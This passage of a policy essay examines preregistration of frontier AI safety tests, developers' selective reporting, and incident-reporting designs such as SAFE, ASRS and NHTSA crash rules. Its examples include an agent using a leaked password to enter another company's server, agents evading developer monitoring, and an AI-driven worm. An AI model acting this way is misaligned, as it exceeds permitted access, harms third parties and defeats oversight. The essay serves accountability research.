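| Test | Name, version and purpose | Dropping a test that went badly, because the entry would have no result |
| Model | Exact version and active safeguards | Testing a weaker or better protected model than the one released |
| Measure | Scoring method and main statistic | Switching to a more flattering measure |
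| Threshold | The score that would cause concern and what would follow | Moving the threshold after seeing the score |
| Runs and conditions | Number of runs, tools and time limits | Reporting only the most flattering run |
| Due date | Latest date for posting the result | Delaying bad news until after release |

In a test of dangerous skills, a lower score makes a model look safer. Suppose a model averages 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. The lowest of ten runs will average about 53 percent. If the developer published only that run, the model would appear to be safely below the 60 percent threshold.

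A developer could also leave the test alone and change the safety framework that explains what each score means. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes it traced weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes under a strict standard, or 30 percent if a vague mention of the subject was enough. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model did most of the initial coding and no second person coded the changes independently. California requires a developer to publish a materially changed framework with a justification within 30 days, but not to list each change. A registry entry should therefore link to a dated copy of the framework in force when the developer registered the test.

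The threshold also needs a rule for mixed results. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes a study of nearly 800 participants that tested whether an Amazon model could help people plan attacks. The outside firm that ran the study concluded that the model was below the overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the model meaningfully improved participants' planning of radiological attacks, and Amazon added safeguards in response. Amazon disclosed the mixed result, which many developers might not have done. A registry entry would also show whether the developer had decided beforehand that an increase in one domain would not cross the overall threshold.

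### How AI tests differ from trials

Registering an AI test in advance evidently need not slow it down. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, published its plan at 16:18 on October 16, 2026 and began its first attempted run 13 minutes later. But a developer could just as quickly run a test without anyone outside the company knowing, look at the score and then register a plan that it already knows will succeed. Drug trials are harder to start in secret because hospitals and patients have to take part.

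Carro and colleagues suggest publishing plans before the test, because reviewers might request changes that would make an earlier secret run less useful. An outside body could provide a stronger safeguard by writing the questions and releasing them only after the developer had registered. Developers could also register a standing plan to run the same tests on every new model, which would stop them from choosing tests to suit each model.

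A drug stays the same throughout a trial and afterwards, but a developer can change a model after testing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that offer models online. None published enough information for an outsider to verify that customers were using the model described in its safety documents. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has repeatedly replaced the model behind it. Developers can also change a model's instructions or safety filters without changing the model itself.

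A registered result should apply only to one dated version of a model and its safeguards. Repeating every test after every small update would be impractical, so the developer should state in advance which changes will require a new test. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers: new capabilities, a measurable shift in behaviour, and changes to important components.

AI also lacks outcome measures as widely accepted as death or a heart attack. Bommasani and colleagues contrast medicine's stronger scientific foundations with the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Registration can't fix this. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* points out that filing a plan in advance does not guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to. A developer could register a test that badly underestimates a model's skills, follow the plan exactly and publish a reassuring score.

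Still, disagreement about measures makes registration more useful in one respect, because a tester has more options to choose from after seeing the data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* identified 29 kinds of analytical choice in its own study. If a developer registers its choices, critics can debate the test's quality without also wondering whether the developer picked it for its result.

AI tests are also much cheaper to repeat than drug trials. Developers can therefore discard unwanted runs more easily, but outsiders could also check a published score within days, which is rarely possible with a drug trial. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or might discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. Without that protection, a registry would depend much more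 on trusting the developer.

Carro and colleagues warn that their protocol may be counterproductive for purely exploratory work, very short timelines, and routine tests whose methods are already settled. A sensible rule would require registration only for tests that a developer relies on when it decides that a model is safe to release. Engineers could run exploratory tests without registering them, but the developer couldn't later cite an unregistered test as its main evidence of safety.

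### Who could refuse an unregistered test

Medical journals made registration common by refusing to publish unregistered trials, and drug companies need regulators' approval to sell their products. AI developers face neither pressure. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests that conferences, journals and funding agencies could encourage registration. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues did not require registration and would have to agree to any mandate. Such a rule would affect academics, but a frontier developer can avoid it by publishing its safety results on its own website. Neither California nor the EU requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

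Voluntary registration has barely begun. Reuel and colleagues' database had a field for a link to a registered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some registered plans may exist without a link, but registration is clearly not normal practice. Carro and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute says it registers its own test plans in advance. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* proposes a tamper-evident format for such plans and describes adoption of this kind of tool as close to zero. It also notes that a draft NIST guide compares setting test criteria in advance to scientific preregistration.

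Governments are the bodies most likely to refuse unregistered tests. SB 53 already requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, so legislators could require the report to rely on registered tests. The EU's AI Office could give less weight to unregistered results in the detailed reports that developers send it. Public agencies that buy AI services could also insist on registration. *Trust but Verify* predicts that many governments will want confidence that developers have tested a model properly before they allow its use, which would give them a reason to ask for registration.

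Officials would also need to know which models exist. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposed that developers report frontier models to national governments before public release. Officials could compare those reports with the registry of tests to find models that had no registered tests. Enforcement should be easier than in medicine, because only a dozen or so companies have published frontier safety frameworks, while thousands of sponsors run clinical trials.

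### Sealed entries and hazardous results

A public plan could reveal that a developer has an unreleased model and roughly what it can do. The developer could instead register a hash of the plan, a short string of characters computed from the file. If the developer later changes even one letter of the plan, its hash will no longer match the registered one. Nobody can reconstruct the plan from the hash, but rivals could guess likely plans and check them against it, so the developer should add some random text to the file before computing the hash.

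*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly-detection software, registered hashes of its files with an outside research registry at four points in October 2026. The entries stayed closed until the first version of the paper was published. Anyone can now check the released plan against the original hash.

An outside registry matters because it independently records when a study's plan was filed. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of AI models that invent the names of software packages, kept its plan in a private repository and acknowledges that only its own researchers vouch for the timestamps.

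A developer could still report selectively by filing 20 sealed entries and opening only the best one. The registry should therefore publish the existence of each sealed entry, the developer's name and the deadline for opening it. If the registry holds only a hash, it can't open the entry itself, but the public will be able to see that the developer missed the deadline. Publishing these details would avoid the main weakness of delayed posting for medical devices, where the public does not know that a hidden trial exists.

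Most entries could become public when the developer releases the model. If the developer never releases it, the entry should become public after a fixed period, perhaps a year, because the company may still use the model internally. A burst of sealed entries might suggest that a new model is coming, but a developer could avoid this by filing one entry for a whole set of tests.

Sealing works for commercial secrets that lose their value over time. It is less useful for a biological protocol or a method of attacking software, which could be just as dangerous a year later. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Their example of a safely published test question has the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps blacked out.

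*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also proposes different levels of access. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how developers train and use their models. Safety test results would also go to independent experts with strong information security and to other developers that share their own results.

Limiting access to vetted researchers protects dangerous details better than publishing them later, but the public then has to trust the people who choose the researchers. A researcher who finds a flaw may also be unable to explain it publicly. Publishing summary results can reduce this problem. A score, its threshold and the number of runs will usually be of little use to an attacker, and they let outsiders check whether the developer followed its plan. In some cases, though, even a summary could point attackers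 to a model that is unusually good at a particular kind of attack. That is a greater risk for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them.

The best arrangement is probably for the company to register a test plan that stays sealed until the model's release, publish a summary that day, and share hazardous details only with vetted reviewers.

### Developers' objections

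Two common objections to registering plans are that it takes too much work and that it prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues reply that most of the work has to be done anyway, and that doing it early can reveal a flaw before an expensive test begins. Researchers may still explore as long as they say which results came from planned analyses. McCaslin and colleagues found that many of their own reporting criteria could be met in a few sentences. The extra work would be small for a study with 800 participants but more noticeable for a team finishing its tests days before a release.

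Developers can also argue that their methods will have improved by the time they run the test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a rapidly changing science in which developers use different methods, partly because their resources differ. A registry could allow for this by accepting amendments that include a date and a reason. *norregel*, for example, published its list of models after the tests instead of before, and declared this as a departure from the plan.

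Amendments need some limit, or a developer could keep adjusting a model until it passed. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system for generating personalised content, took a stricter approach. It fixed the scoring and stopping rules, capped the number of changes to the system and kept every failed attempt. It also barred the researchers from using the final test data to improve the system and then presenting the same test as independent evidence.

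A more serious objection is that registration could penalise the most careful developers. A company that registers 50 tests will probably have more alarming results to publish than one that registers five. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting a minimum list of tests for every frontier developer and publishing the number of tests next to the results. They would have to revise the list regularly, and developers might concentrate on the listed risks at the expense of others.

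### What outsiders could learn about trends

People who track AI progress now rely mostly on the scores that developers choose to announce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates an AI market in which a developer's published benchmark score can never fall, because only its best result so far counts. The paper assumes that companies report this way and does not measure whether they do. If the assumption is roughly right, the public record will omit setbacks and make progress look smoother than it is.

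A registry would include the disappointing results and the date of each test, which could be months before the model's release. Once sealed entries were opened, forecasters could work out how long each capability had existed before the public learnt of it. They could then allow for a similar delay when estimating what unreleased models can do.

Registered conditions would also make scores easier to compare over time. In McCaslin and colleagues' illustration, the same model gains 16 points from better scaffolding, more resources and several attempts. A forecaster who compared last year's basic test with this year's more generous one might mistake that gain for an improvement in the model. When a benchmark became too easy, developers could run both the old and new tests on at least one model, so forecasters could link the two sets of scores.

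McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to predict how their models will perform in the near future. If developers registered these predictions with dates, outsiders could check their accuracy and decide how much weight to give later ones.

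## Applying incident-reporting rules to frontier AI

Developers can register safety tests in advance, but they can report accidents only after they happen, so incident-reporting rules have to require or encourage companies to describe what went wrong. Drug regulators and aviation agencies do this in different ways, and a legislature could combine their approaches.

Suppose that while a developer is testing a new agent, the agent finds a leaked password and uses it to enter another company's server. The agent opens some files, changes nothing and leaves. An engineer notices the intrusion in the logs four days later.

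If the government treated this incident the way the FDA treats a serious drug reaction, the developer would have to report it, and anyone could read the report online, including the names of the company and the model. Customers could compare models, and researchers could look for similar cases. But the developer's lawyers would review every sentence first, so the report might contain little about the cause.

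Under a system like ASRS, the engineer could choose to report the incident to a body that has no power to punish anyone. An analyst would phone her to ask how the agent got the password and why the company's monitoring missed it. The body would later publish the lesson without names. Other developers might learn more this way, but outsiders could not hold the company responsible, and the engineer might not report at all.

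In a two-part system, the developer must report serious harm under its own name and may report near misses in confidence. The break-in could count as either, because the agent entered a real company's server but did no damage. Much of the disagreement among people who favour a two-part system is about cases like this.

### What developers should have to report

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 reporting systems for drugs, aircraft, software and other products. The Stanford researchers would at first require developers to report only a narrow class of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. Companies and users could report less serious harm voluntarily. They argue that a broad duty to report would overwhelm agencies with minor reports, and note that the US AI Safety Institute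 had a budget of only $10 million in fiscal 2024.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes adding a channel for journalists, watchdogs and the public to report incidents. It also recommends an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents. Dixon and Frase found that relying on voluntary reports in healthcare had left incidents unreported and produced data that analysts could not compare.

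*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine industries and concludes that systems using a single channel both to learn from incidents and to punish companies are rare, because a company that expects a fine for what it volunteers will volunteer very little. The paper does not recommend one design for AI, but its findings favour separate channels.

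The sharpest disagreement is over near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. In most industries, reporting near misses is voluntary. GovAI would require frontier developers to report them, including events during training, testing and internal use.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that before releasing a model, a developer must write a structured argument that it does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. For example, a company that had claimed its agent could not get past a certain barrier would have to report the first time it did, even if no one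 was hurt. A company could reduce its reporting duty under this definition by making fewer or vaguer claims.

Companies exploit gaps in definitions. Some state data-breach laws exempted encrypted data, and Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari showing that companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. A duty to report "any unauthorised entry into an outside system" would be harder to evade than a duty to report "serious" incidents, because it depends on what the agent did rather than on how serious the company thinks it was.

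A House bill introduced on June 25, 2026 would create another trigger for reporting by requiring developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A developer could discover such a capability in a test before any incident occurred.

Developers also can't report incidents they can't see. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, other people run it on their own computers and the company has no logs of what they do. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Reports about such models would have to come from victims, users and the companies that host the models.

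Most users would probably not think to report an AI problem to a government agency. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81 percent of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10 percent told the authorities. A law could require AI companies to pass serious complaints on to the agency, as drug makers must.

### The evidence behind a report

A short account of an agent's behaviour may be useless to an investigator. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report about a compromised agent should contain. An incident involving an agent develops over a sequence of steps, so the paper recommends recording the agent's messages, the tools it used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much freedom it had to act.

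Companies have to save these records before they know they will need them. EU law requires some AI systems' logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who gradually tampers with an agent might go unnoticed for longer than that. GovAI wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve. It also wants more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, since a company that discovers a break-in may not know whose agent was responsible.

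Full records may contain customers' data, passwords or a working method of attack, so a central store of them would be a tempting target for hackers. A regulator could reduce that risk by collecting only a summary and requiring the company to keep the full records for investigators.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The technology industry has proposed its own version of ASRS. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). An industry group called the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Nvidia, Hugging Face and Cisco, wrote the draft. SAFE would collect reports in confidence, look for recurring failures, and publish advice and tests that other companies could use.

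Its members would agree to report any unauthorised access to an outside system by an AI system, any breach of confidential information and certain near misses. The company's beliefs would not matter. A developer that thought its agent was attacking a simulated network would still have to report that the network was real. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive, the draft sets these deadlines:

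- as soon as possible for telling an affected organisation, and 72 hours for telling customers of a credible data exposure
- four business days for a confidential report to SAFE
- 30 days for a preliminary public report, where appropriate
- 90 days for an update on repairs.

SAFE's list of reportable events would have covered the Hugging Face breach, which fell below California's threshold. But Cybersecurity Dive notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance, so its rules would not bind the two developers whose agents caused the best-known incidents.

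The draft also lacks two things that made ASRS attractive to pilots, the first of which is immunity. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that regulators and injured parties would keep their legal rights, so a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs that a company had saved for SAFE. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but agreeing with a draft is much less risky for a company than reporting its own break-in.

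The other is a public body to receive the reports. Under the draft, governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who once reported his own mistake to NASA, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that this would let a small group of companies decide what counts as an incident. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. He would let the company whose system failed correct errors, but not give it the final say on publication. A company could presumably cite legal or security reasons for delaying its 30-day report under the draft, and Accascina's rule would make that harder.

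Frontier developers already have a more private arrangement. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with one another. Outsiders don't know how often they do so. The arrangement can warn member companies quickly, but smaller developers, customers and legislators can't see what is shared.

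### Why a few companies can't stay anonymous

NASA receives roughly 10,000 aviation safety reports a month from people in many jobs at many airlines. Only a dozen or so companies have published frontier safety frameworks, so even with the developer's name removed, an AI incident report could have come from only a few companies.

Published totals can still reveal how many incidents a company reported. If two developers file reports and the published total is 7, a developer that filed 4 knows that the other filed 3. With a third contributor, it would know only that the other two filed 3 between them. But if one of those two had already announced its only incident, the first developer could work out that the remaining one had filed 2.

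Statistical agencies often publish a figure only if a minimum number of companies contributed to it. Three is a common minimum, but it may not be enough when one company accounts for most of the total. If three developers filed 18, 1 and 1 incident reports, either of the small contributors could subtract its own report from the published total of 20 and learn that the other two had filed 19 between them. If it knew that one of those two had very few incidents, it could conclude that the other had filed nearly all 19. Agencies therefore often withhold totals that one company dominates.

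They also have to stop readers from recovering a hidden number by subtraction. Suppose that five developers file 16 reports in a year and the minimum is three contributors:

| Type of incident | Reports | Developers that filed | Can the agency publish the number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent entered an outside system | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Agent evaded its developer's monitoring | 5 | 3 | Yes, taken alone |
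| Someone stole a model's weights | 2 | 1 | No |
| All incidents | 16 | 5 | Yes |

If the agency hides only the number of thefts, anyone can work it out by subtracting 9 and 5 from the total of 16. The agency therefore has to hide a second row, probably the one on evading monitoring, even though that row meets the minimum. Readers would then see 9 break-ins and 16 total incidents, but would not learn that anyone had stolen a model.

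New hazards are likely to appear at one or two companies first, so a minimum-contributor rule would tend to hide them when a warning would be most useful. The agency could combine several years of data or merge categories until enough companies had contributed, but the figures would then be late or vague.

A confidential reporting system for frontier AI could publish lessons without incident counts, much as NASA's aviation alerts do. A warning such as "Remove real passwords from test environments, because agents will try them" doesn't identify anyone, and other developers can act on it the same day. However, such warnings don't let outsiders judge a particular company, so they can't replace a report that names the company when somebody has been harmed.

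### Counting incidents against use

Even complete counts would be hard to interpret without exposure data. If agents cause 10 incidents in 1 million hours of work one year and 20 in 4 million hours the next, the count doubles, but the rate falls by half, from 10 per million hours to 5.

The outside organisations' insurers care about the number of incidents, because twice as many of those organisations may have suffered a break-in, while someone deciding whether newer agents are safer needs the rate. With so few incidents, chance could also explain much of the change. A standard 95 percent confidence interval puts the second year's rate between about 23 and 107 percent of the first year's, so the figures don't quite rule out the possibility that nothing had improved.

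Without usage figures, researchers resort to weak substitutes. For example, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people could make deepfakes by counting the users of the software site GitHub who had bookmarked the leading deepfake programs.

Developers could publish better figures in bands, without giving their exact numbers to competitors, but the bands would need to be narrow enough to show whether a rate had changed. If the company with 20 incidents reported only that its agents had worked between 3 million and 10 million hours, its rate could be anywhere from 2 to 6.7 incidents per million hours. If it had reported 1 million to 3 million hours for the previous year's 10 incidents, that year's rate could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10. These ranges overlap, so nobody could tell whether the rate had fallen. Bands of 1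 million to 1.5 million hours for the earlier year and 3.5 million to 5 million for the later one would show that it had.

A regulator that knew the exact hours could calculate the rate itself. But it should not publish an exact rate next to an exact count, because anyone could divide 20 incidents by 5 per million hours and work out the total of 4 million hours.

Some usage figures are less sensitive than others. Companies like to announce how many customers they have, and Matias and Zhang note that Meta's agent system Muse quickly reached more than four million users. Counts of users, or of the hours customers' agents spend with internet access, could therefore appear in fairly narrow bands. Developers have better reason to protect the hours agents spend on in-house research, because those hours would show rivals how much computing power the research uses. These could appear in wide bands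 or in an industry total that satisfied a minimum-contributor rule.

An hour of use is still a crude measure. An agent that can run code on the open internet has more chances to do damage than one that summarises documents, and a faster agent does more in each hour. Developers would need to report hours with internet access separately. They should also publish roughly what share of their agents' logs they check, because otherwise a company that finds more incidents by checking more logs will appear more dangerous.

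### Immunity for employees and companies

ASRS protects the individual who reports an inadvertent violation. If the engineer in the example had left the password where the agent could find it, she would be in a similar position to a pilot who set the wrong altitude. But she has no licence for a regulator to take away, so she is more likely to fear her employer.

For employees, protection would mainly mean a ban on retaliation. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes whistleblower protection for people who report credible threats to a national incident hub. The public would lose little by this, since the company would remain liable for whatever its agent did. An engineer might still find the protection hard to use, because if only four people worked on a test, her managers could guess who had made the report.

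Immunity for a company could mean a smaller fine from a regulator, a law that stops plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, or a law that excuses the company from liability for the incident itself. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly and openly from punitive enforcement, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. Kolt and colleagues also favour a legal safe harbour for companies that take part, and suggest that developers in a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually for cooperating in good faith. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours in a pilot.

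The argument for shielding companies is that fear of lawsuits discourages them from reporting incidents and can even discourage them from keeping records. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report. They also warn that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect to have to produce them in court.

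Shielding companies is riskier than shielding pilots, though. A pilot with immunity from fines still has every reason to avoid a crash, because the pilot is on board. A developer may lose little when its AI agent damages someone else's business. The developer also decides how much to spend on monitoring and how soon to release a model, and liability is one of the few things that make carelessness expensive. If reporting an incident also gave the developer immunity from private lawsuits, victims could not recover their losses from it.

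Immunity may not make companies much more candid either. Suppose a regulator would fine a developer $1 million for an incident. If the regulator has an even chance of finding out anyway, a waiver is worth $500,000 on average. If the chance is 1 in 50, the waiver is worth $20,000, and few companies would accept bad publicity for that amount. Pilots know that controllers may have recorded their mistakes, but a reader who commented on Accascina's article in CircleID pointed out that nobody has a comparable view of what AI agents do. He also doubted that lawmakers could sell immunity for AI companies to voters after a summer of break-ins. A penalty for concealment would probably encourage more reports than a waiver alone, as long as the regulator had some way to discover what companies hid.

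In November 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on a software company's news page. Leniency by federal agencies would not stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing. The recommendation also seems to reverse aviation's approach, which waives penalties for minor violations but not after an accident.

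A narrower protection would cover only the report. Congress already protects the copy of safety data that an airline volunteers to the FAA, while leaving the underlying facts open to discovery by other means. Under a similar rule, a developer could write a frank analysis for other engineers, and Hugging Face's lawyers could still demand the original logs. The company would have somewhat less incentive to report than under a broader protection, but the rule would take very little from the victim.

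### Who could play NASA's part

NASA was well suited to run ASRS because it understood flying and could not punish pilots. Croxton and colleagues propose that NIST, the US standards agency, run an equivalent hub for AI. NIST does not enforce rules, works closely with companies and already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. They estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to the data, unless they refused to share a redacted version of their own reports.

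But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so developers might doubt that it could keep a report from the rest of the government. Under the October 2026 guidance, it shares the job of receiving reports with the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, a cybersecurity agency. To be as independent as NASA is from the FAA, NIST would need a law barring it from passing on names, with exceptions like ASRS's for crimes and accidents. It would also have to find analysts who understand frontier models but don't own shares in the companies that make them.

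A regulator would be a poor choice to receive confidential reports, even if it promised leniency. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid seeking reports that would make their supervision look bad. But a regulator is the natural recipient of compulsory reports, since it can demand missing details and punish delay.

CSET's proposal would create an investigation board for AI similar to the NTSB, which investigates crashes without regulating airlines. The board could investigate a few major incidents in depth and publish findings that name the companies. It would be less useful for hundreds of near misses, each of which might need only a phone call and a warning. Accascina would also give international bodies such as the OECD a role in defining incidents and distributing the lessons, but no access to confidential reports.

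Having a neutral body receive reports does not guarantee success. NASA also runs the confidential reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI would resemble the railways more than aviation. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Aviation's programmes also rely on labour unions, which are rare in AI companies.

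Reporting to too many authorities would also cause problems. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. California, New York and the EU already have separate rules for frontier developers. A single form that went to every relevant authority would save companies work and make it easier to recognise when two reports describe the same incident.

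### Crash reports for automated driving

Federal rules on automated-driving crashes are the closest existing model for compulsory, named reports about AI. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, ordered more than 100 manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The order covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds, so the company can't avoid reporting by blaming the driver.

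NHTSA publishes the reports with the names of the company and the vehicle model. A company may claim that three items are confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. In June 2025 the agency relaxed several of the rules:

| | Before June 2025 | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day after the company learns of the crash, with an update after ten days | Five days |
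| Driver-assistance crash whose only trigger was that a vehicle needed towing | Company must report | No report required |
| Minor crashes of self-driving cars | Monthly report of any property damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000 |

Gailmard and colleagues cite the one-day deadline as a model for AI, but NHTSA had dropped it before their article appeared. The extra days may make the first report more accurate. Because the reporting rules also became narrower, a fall in reported driver-assistance crashes after June 2025 would not show that the systems had become safer.

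Tesla has routinely redacted the narratives in its crash reports, and *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for details of the crashes. In 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep those details secret, arguing that rivals could use the software versions to judge how well each one performed, which is also why safety researchers want them. An AI developer could make Tesla's argument about the name of the model behind an incident, so a legislature that wants the name made public should explicitly require its publication.

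Comparisons between companies have been just as contentious. Reuters found that Tesla accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported by mid-October 2024. But Tesla had far more cars with driver assistance on the road than most rivals, and its cars automatically send it crash data, while some manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the counts for the number of vehicles or the distance they travelled.

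California collects that missing denominator for self-driving tests. Companies must report their collisions and the miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate a collision rate. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with a public database built largely from news stories, which held 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. Its reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, and it had no incidents for 57 percent of months. The researchers concluded that counts from such a database could not establish the risk on their own.

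NHTSA has also had to check whether companies report fully and on time. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, the company omitted the dragging from its reports to the agency. It agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months late.

The agency could catch Cruise's omission because there was an injured woman, a video and a police investigation. Similarly, if an AI agent breaks into another company, that company may discover the break-in. But if the agent only gets past its developer's internal controls, the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs. A regulator would need the right to inspect those logs before it could enforce a similar rule.
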